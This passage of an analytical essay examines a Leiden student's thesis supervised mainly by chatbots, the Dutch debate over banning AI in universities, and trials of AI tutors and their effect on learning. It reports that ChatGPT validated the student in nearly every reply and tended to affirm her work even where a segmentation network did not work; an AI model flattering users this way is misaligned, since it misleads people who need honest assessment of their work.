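Cai also quantified what happened in the chats by dividing them into exchanges (one message from her and the reply) and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o sort them. There were 262 exchanges about code, all with Claude Sonnet 4, and 473 from two long emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

| Share of exchanges | According to Claude | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
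| *262 about code* | | |
| mainly direct problem-solving | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| writing code | 23.3% | 9.2% |
| recommending good practice | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| *473 about emotions* | | |
| validation | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| suggestions | 16.7% | 31.9% |
| hope | 63.8% | 77.2% |
| anxiety | 21.6% | 11.2% |

Most of the help with code solved the problem at hand, and the rest taught Cai something. The two raters agreed on 86.3% of the exchanges, but they would have agreed on 0.718 × 0.802 + 0.282 × 0.198, or about 63%, if they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.863 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632), or 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also had to choose one label for each exchange, although they had earlier decided that about half of the kinds of help both solved a problem and taught something. A reply that fixes an error and explains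 it could get either label, so the labels don't show that Cai learned nothing from three quarters of the exchanges.

Her "combined" percentages are easier to misread. She gives 32.5% for writing code, which is Claude's 23.3% plus GPT-4o's 9.2%. Both models rated the same exchanges, so the sum is not a share of the conversations. By this method, a kind of help that both models found in every exchange would come to 200%. The average for writing code is about 16%, but it doesn't show that Claude found this kind of help two and a half times as often as GPT-4o. Her combined figures of 32.1% for explanations and 30.5% for debugging have the same problems.

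Only 1.5% to 2.7% of the code exchanges contained guidance on the direction of the research, which Cai sees as a sign that AI has little capacity for strategy. She may be right, but she had set these chats aside for code, so the AI may have given little guidance because few of the questions called for it.

The emotional conversations ran from mid-April to 17 July. Cai used ChatGPT as a kind of journal that answers back. She felt isolated at times, especially early on, when she didn't know whether the project was within her abilities and other people questioned it instead of supporting her. In nearly every reply, ChatGPT told her that her feelings made sense. She calls this consistent "mediocre" support, worse than what a supervisor who really cares can give, but always available.

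Because she usually turned to AI when she felt low, she takes the large amount of hope and confidence in these exchanges as indirect evidence that the conversations cheered her up. Haring asked in the margin, "Do you mean that the tool PROVIDED hope & confidence?" The percentages can't show whether it did, because the raters read her messages together with ChatGPT's replies, so some of the hope they found may have been in the replies, and nobody measured her mood before and after. Her own account of feeling better is stronger evidence. The habit of taking the user's side does less harm here, because someone who feels alone often wants to be heard. It did more harm with the segmentation network, where the user needed to know whether the network worked.

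### A high grade and a hostile reception

The thesis received an 8.5 out of 10. Haring, who had devised the experiment, assessed the thesis, but so did a second reader. Suzan Verberne, a professor of natural language processing who chairs the Board of Examiners, told Leiden University that the thesis had to meet the same criteria as any other. The grade shows that a student can write a very good thesis this way, but not whether the chatbots made it better, because nobody knows what Cai would have achieved with Haring's guidance or with none.

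Verberne also warned that the approach requires "a high achieving, very independent student" who can think critically, since ChatGPT almost always sounds positive unless the user tells it not to. Cai was such a student and came up with the test that exposed the problem with the segmentation network. A less critical student might have believed the praise and carried on for weeks. Her results are therefore a poor guide to how students who most need a supervisor would fare. She also judged her own supervision and admits she had a stake in showing that it could work.

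The six lessons in Haring's article stay close to what Cai found:

1. AI is available day and night, has endless patience and is never grumpy.
2. It is most useful as a partner in conversation, and students shouldn't let it take parts of the project out of their hands.
3. It can improve the structure and wording of a text and help with programming or statistics.
4. It can plan and monitor progress, but it can't give a student a stern look.
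5. It is reasonably good at moral support, perhaps better than expected.
6. It can't reflect critically enough on the project, because its knowledge is still too superficial and most commercial tools tend to affirm what the user says. A student can tell it to act as a critic, but that takes discipline.

He finds the lessons "quite positive" overall, although he says the last one weighs particularly heavily. It should, because it undercuts some of the others. A conversation partner who never objects is much less useful, and endless patience doesn't help a student who is doing the wrong thing.

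Haring wrote that AI's knowledge was too superficial "at the moment", and the models Cai used were soon superseded. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two weeks before the date on her thesis. A more capable model might well have suggested the test on other pictures. The Tuesday reports failed because nobody would mind if she skipped them, and it is less clear that a better model would have changed that.

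Haring also drew a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. He told Leiden University that AI could perhaps do some supervision, while "the social and emotional support should be left to humans". The lunches and the logbook support him about social support. But the chatbots were tolerably good at comforting Cai and bad at criticising her work, so if humans kept the tasks AI does worst, they would start with criticism. His division makes more sense as a view of what a university owes its students than as a finding about what AI can do.

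According to Erasmus Magazine, some people wrote that the experiment was unethical, irresponsible, "pure poverty" and even disgusting, and critics feared it would give populists an excuse to cut education budgets further. Haring replied that he had never suggested automating thesis supervision completely. He had wanted to ask what universities can still teach students and which tasks they are willing to outsource. He also doubted that using a commercial product like ChatGPT for supervision would be wise in the long run.

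Utrecht University's *Media contributions* also lists the interview in U-Today, the University of Twente's news site, under a Dutch headline that kept his milder phrase, "haast dom" ("almost stupid").

His reply is fair as far as his own proposal goes, and his article makes the same point. But the fear of budget cuts doesn't depend on what he intended. An administrator who wants to save money could cite the 8.5 and leave out the conditions, which included an unusually able student, a professor who read her logbook and a weekly lunch. Haring doesn't seem to have made a habit of supervising with chatbots. LIACS, the Leiden computer science institute where Cai graduated, lists four theses under his name for 2025–2026, each with a human co-supervisor. The list doesn't show how much those students relied on chatbots.

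## What students and workers should still do themselves

Extending his comparison of AI with the internet, Haring told Erasmus Magazine that knowledge has become less important since everyone has an encyclopedia in their phone, "and now thinking is becoming less important too." He calls this outsourcing thinking, or letting a machine do part of the reasoning a person used to do. Asked whether he meant critical thinking too, he said that it was still relevant, but perhaps less so for certain reasoning tasks. He described critical thinking as more inquisitive and more precise, but found it hard to say exactly how academic reflection differs from constructing a logical argument.

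### Which thinking to hand over

Suppose, for example, that students who use a chatbot write better theses. If a better thesis means that its author has learned more, then chatbots help students learn. A machine can easily draw that conclusion. Critical thinking starts with doubting that a better thesis means more learning, because a chatbot can improve a thesis without teaching its author anything. Haring told the magazine that theses had become much better since ChatGPT arrived, because almost all students use AI. That improvement is weak evidence that students are learning more.

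This difference doesn't neatly separate what people should keep doing themselves from what they can hand over. When Haring asks AI for counterarguments and for what he has overlooked, he outsources some of the inquisitive part too, but he still decides which of its answers matter. That works for someone who has written books for over twenty years, but a first-year student is still learning to make such decisions.

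In *GenAI aan rechtenfaculteiten*, the Dutch law lecturers van Laarhoven and van Vugt (2025) argue that experienced colleagues who boast that they can tell sense from nonsense in generated text can do so because they did the work themselves for years. They also believe that search engines have left students with less general knowledge, which makes it harder for them to put new information in context or recognise a falsehood. This is their impression, without measurements to support it, but if they are right, Haring's comparison with the internet is a reason to worry.

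Their main objection, which would stand even if chatbots never made a mistake, is that students need to put in their own "vlieguren" (flying hours), errors included. Nobody learns to drive by taking lessons in a self-driving car. Haring could answer that most graduates will have a chatbot available for the rest of their careers. That answer is good enough for formatting references, but much weaker for any skill that people need in order to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

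### The call for a ban

In June 2025, the open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (Guest, van Rooij et al., 2025) asked Dutch universities to ban AI for student assignments, as they ban essay mills (companies that write essays for money). It also asked them to keep AI out of their software, stop repeating the industry's hype, protect lecturers who enforce such rules and keep the debate free of industry money. More than 2,000 people have signed it. Two weeks later, a counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asked the same universities to keep AI.

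In 2024 Haring had called it "very foolish" not to allow ChatGPT, and he now called a ban "completely nonsensical", asking what people thought students were doing at home. He thinks it likely that students are learning to think for themselves less well, but he doesn't believe a ban would change that. He wants universities to find better ways to use the tool.

His point about enforcement is reasonable for homework. A political scientist at Leiden told van der Klok that proving a student has used AI is virtually impossible. But the point is weak for classroom work, where a lecturer can see the screens. A rule that people can break may also do some good, which is why universities forbid essay mills even though they rarely catch the customers. His other argument, that AI is "here to stay", is a prediction about what students will do and doesn't settle what a university should encourage. Researchers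 quoted by Radboud University reject the claim that AI is inevitable and say that universities shouldn't follow industry trends uncritically.

Haring and the letter's signatories disagree less than their language suggests, because he would restrict AI too. He wondered whether universities should make students write by hand or put them in a booth, and answered, "Perhaps at the beginning of the programme." The law lecturers would let a committee approve uses of AI that have proved valuable. The remaining dispute is mostly about unsupervised work later in the degree, and it depends on whether AI harms learning. Guest and colleagues write that research has shown it does. Haring hopes for a chatbot that helps students without doing the work for them.

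### Tutors that keep the answer to themselves

Haring imagined that "in a few years" there would be an AI tool for education that supervised students without spoon-feeding them. Simple versions already existed. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes one whose makers instructed it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try first. Leiden University's *Chatbot as tutor ‘can help students achieve learning goals’* (2025) reports that the Faculty of Humanities at Haring's university was developing tutor bots by January 2025.

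The best-known test of the idea compared such a tutor with a plain chatbot. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help on very similar problems. About fifty classes were divided into three groups for the practice. The first group had only books and notes. The second had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third had the same window, but the model had hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers, along with the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils often make.

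An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores from which these figures follow, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the first group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers put that question to the chatbot ten times for each problem, it was right only about half the time. Still, they concluded that its errors did less damage than the pupils' habit of using it as a crutch. If so, today's far more accurate chatbots could make the problem worse, because pupils have even less reason to work out the answer. The pupils with the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others.

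The guarded tutor prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results, although the pupils who used it believed it had. This somewhat supports Haring's hope, but less than one might expect from the 127% improvement in practice scores.

A second trial had a more positive result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the rooms could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test taken without help immediately afterwards, they averaged 63.5%, against 56.3% for the others. Some students broke the rules during the test, which may account for about a fifth of the difference. A week later the ChatGPT group was still about four points ahead, although a gap that size could just about be due to chance.

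The difference between the two trials probably has to do with what the students were learning. The Turkish pupils had to practise a procedure, and anyone who asked for the answer skipped the practice. The Americans mainly had to understand new facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, and more than half of those allowed to use it asked it for explanations. The few who had it write for them got much better grades for their first essay, but that advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. By Contractor and Reyes's percentages, this group was only about half a dozen students, who had also chosen to work that way, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

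But it fits the other trials that they review. In six experiments, researchers steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, and in four of them those learners did better on later tests than learners who used the same AI freely. In the Turkish trial, which is one of the four, students with the guarded tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than students with the plain chatbot, and nearly all of that difference came from avoiding the harm that the plain chatbot did. The letter's flat statement that AI use hinders learning is therefore too strong, because it describes only the easiest way of using AI.

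AI can also do well against human tutors. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people two practice tests for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate programmes. Between the tests, each person spent an hour with a human tutor, with one of 13 AI tutors or watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Over the whole exam, it was about as good as human tutoring, though the researchers couldn't establish that the two were equal on the verbal questions alone. The second test came right after the lesson, so it doesn't show what people remembered later.

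Results over a longer period are more modest. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with over 6,000 American pupils. The most promising results came when pupils had help from AI and had to get three problems in a row right before moving on. Even then, the gains on later tests were only marginally significant, and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

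All of these tutors taught material with known answers. The guarded tutor in Turkey used solutions that teachers had written, but nobody can write the solution to a thesis beforehand. Teachers also watched the pupils to make sure they didn't open another program. A student at home can get a hint from the university's tutor and then ask ChatGPT for the answer. Haring's question about what students do at home is therefore as much an objection to his tutor as to a ban.

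### When to allow the calculator

Haring pointed out that schools teach children sums before giving them a calculator, and that even so, people today are worse at mental arithmetic than people were a hundred years ago. He expects something similar with AI and accepts some loss, as long as students don't become "structurally dumber". He therefore suggested restricting AI early in a degree and allowing more of it later.

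But a calculator only does the sum someone types in, while a chatbot can also work out which sum is needed and explain the result. Students also keep starting on new things, whereas children learn arithmetic once. A physics student told van der Klok that students learn programming in their first year and apply it in the lab in their second, which is when she secretly had ChatGPT write her code. Another student got an eight out of ten for programming thanks to ChatGPT. During his final research project, with someone looking over his shoulder, he found out that he couldn't program, and he switched to mathematics.

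The calculator rule therefore makes more sense when applied by skill than by year of study. By the time they start their thesis, students may have earned the right to let AI correct their spelling, but most have never planned a large research project. Allowing more AI in later years would give them the most help just when they are beginners at the most difficult thing they will do at university.

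Haring would judge a thesis by whether the student is its "owner", which he says quickly becomes clear in the defence. A few good questions will probably expose a student who hasn't read their own thesis, but are less likely to expose one who let a chatbot make all the choices and then studied them carefully, as the physics student did with the steps in her code. Haring also relies on the supervisor, who talks to the student along the way and notices whether they understand the subject. In his own experiment with AI supervision, he gave up most of those conversations.

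Haring said that writing forces people to think carefully, but that it helps some people more than others. One of his students, who was interested in street litter, learned more from regular bike rides to photograph it than from writing. The American trial gives him some support, since the students with ChatGPT spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and learned more. But how much writing matters also depends on the subject. Photographs can be part of a study of litter, but law consists largely of language, as van Laarhoven and van Vugt point out, so a law student who can't explain a rule in their own words hasn't understood it.

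Haring's last piece of advice is to ask students how to use AI wisely, because they "know everything about it". Vox's *How AI is turning education upside down* quotes Jan Bransen, a philosopher at Radboud University, who also wants to know what students see as responsible use. Students certainly know which tricks their classmates use, but they are less reliable judges of how AI affects their learning. The Turkish pupils misjudged this effect, and the American students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their later score by 25 percentage points, over six times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed about right.

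### What Dutch universities do in 2026

Dutch universities have no single policy on AI. In January 2026, a headline in the newspaper NRC, *Wat zijn scripties waard, nu AI meeschrijft* (2026), quoted the complaint that examiners no longer know whether they are assessing the student or the chatbot. *A chatbot as a tutor* (van den Krommenacker, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Rik van Noord teaches students in Groningen to use chatbots as tutors, but warns that people who rely on AI too much lose skills.

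Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education in Amsterdam and one of the people behind the open letter, sees many colleagues moving away from homework. In *AI in week 44* (Hermans, 2026), she writes that they have replaced long written assignments with oral exams, presentations and exams on site, and that some ban laptops from the lecture hall. The changes took no more meetings than they would have had anyway. Haring had predicted that theses wouldn't disappear soon because education is "a conservative world", but Hermans finds it surprisingly adaptable. This is one professor's impression, but the changes she describes would suit both her and Haring, since an oral exam prevents students from using a chatbot and tests whether they own their work.

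### Diggers and carpenters

Haring is just as relaxed about jobs. He told Witte in 2023 that people wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine takes is gone. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy. His example was the excavator, which put diggers out of work but also sped up digging, so builders needed more carpenters, and many diggers became carpenters. New jobs that nobody had thought of also appear, such as playing video games for a paying audience.

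Haring is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but that doesn't guarantee that demand will grow enough to keep everyone busy, or that the new work will pay as well. Suppose a house takes 100 hours of digging and 400 of carpentry, and a town builds ten houses a year, or 5,000 hours of work. If an excavator cuts the digging to ten hours per house, the town has to build just over twelve houses a year to keep everyone busy, and nearly 900 hours of work move from digging to carpentry. That seems feasible, because houses have become cheaper. But if a second machine halves the carpentry, the town has to build almost 24 houses a year. Also, unlike an excavator, which can't do carpentry, a chatbot can help with both a worker's old office job and the one they retrain for.

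Haring's diggers had to learn carpentry, too, and the evidence on whether AI helps workers learn is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not their junior colleagues'. In another study, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a test without it. Neither study measured employment, so they can't confirm or refute Haring's forecast. But they suggest that retraining may be hardest for newcomers, who don't yet have the experience to judge AI output.

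Haring worries more about the quality of work than its quantity. He told Witte about companies that make employees wear a smartwatch and stop their pay when they go to the toilet. An ice cream maker could use an algorithm to predict a rush and call in staff minutes beforehand. He finds such practices distressing.

By 2025 Haring expected the human side of work to become more important. General practitioners had told him they have three tasks: making a first diagnosis, treating or referring the patient, and listening sympathetically. He thinks machines will increasingly handle the first two and people will keep the third. He expects a similar change in education, with "the interpersonal" becoming more important than the intellectual. But the doctor's tasks are hard to separate. A patient who comes about a sore knee may mention on the way out that she has been losing weight, and a doctor who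 only listens, without thinking about diagnoses, may not realise how important that is.

### Who answers for the machine

Haring believes that people who follow their GPS into a canal have stopped thinking for themselves. He made the same point about the recipe app that recommended chlorine gas, arguing that nobody would take that advice from a neighbour. Machines process more data than people do, and more consistently, but people have to oversee them, and "the final responsibility lies with us".

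To reject the recipe, a person has to know that chlorine gas is poisonous, and Haring says this kind of knowledge has become less important. Responsibility therefore limits how much thinking people can outsource. Bastani and colleagues make a similar point by citing the American aviation authority, which advised pilots to use the autopilot as little as possible so that they could still fly when it failed. By the same reasoning, a doctor who is responsible for a machine's diagnoses has to keep making some herself.

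How much responsibility people bear for a machine's mistakes also depends on whether they can check its output. A driver can look up from the GPS and see the canal, but an official who has to approve a hundred machine-written decisions a day can't check them properly. It would be unfair to blame only the official and not whoever set the pace or built the system.

Haring told Witte that governments should break up monopolies, that he appreciates Europe's strict rules and that Europe should start its own AI projects. Many Dutch academics share his concerns. In May 2025, van Rijswijk-Deij, van den Hooff and colleagues urged universities to depend less on American technology companies in *Open brief over digitale autonomie van Nederlandse universiteiten*. Thousands of staff signed the letter, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech*, and they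 want results within three years.

José van Dijck, a professor of media who helped start that campaign, draws a different lesson from the calculator. In her Kohnstamm lecture, van Dijck (2026) follows classroom technology from the calculator to ChatGPT and argues that people who outsource skills to machines become ever more dependent on them. Haring hasn't reconciled his two positions. He wants a few large companies to have less power, yet he calls students almost stupid if they don't use the best-known product of one of them. A tutor run by the universities would ease the conflict and address his doubts about commercial products, but until students have an alternative they like as much, his advice sends them to OpenAI.
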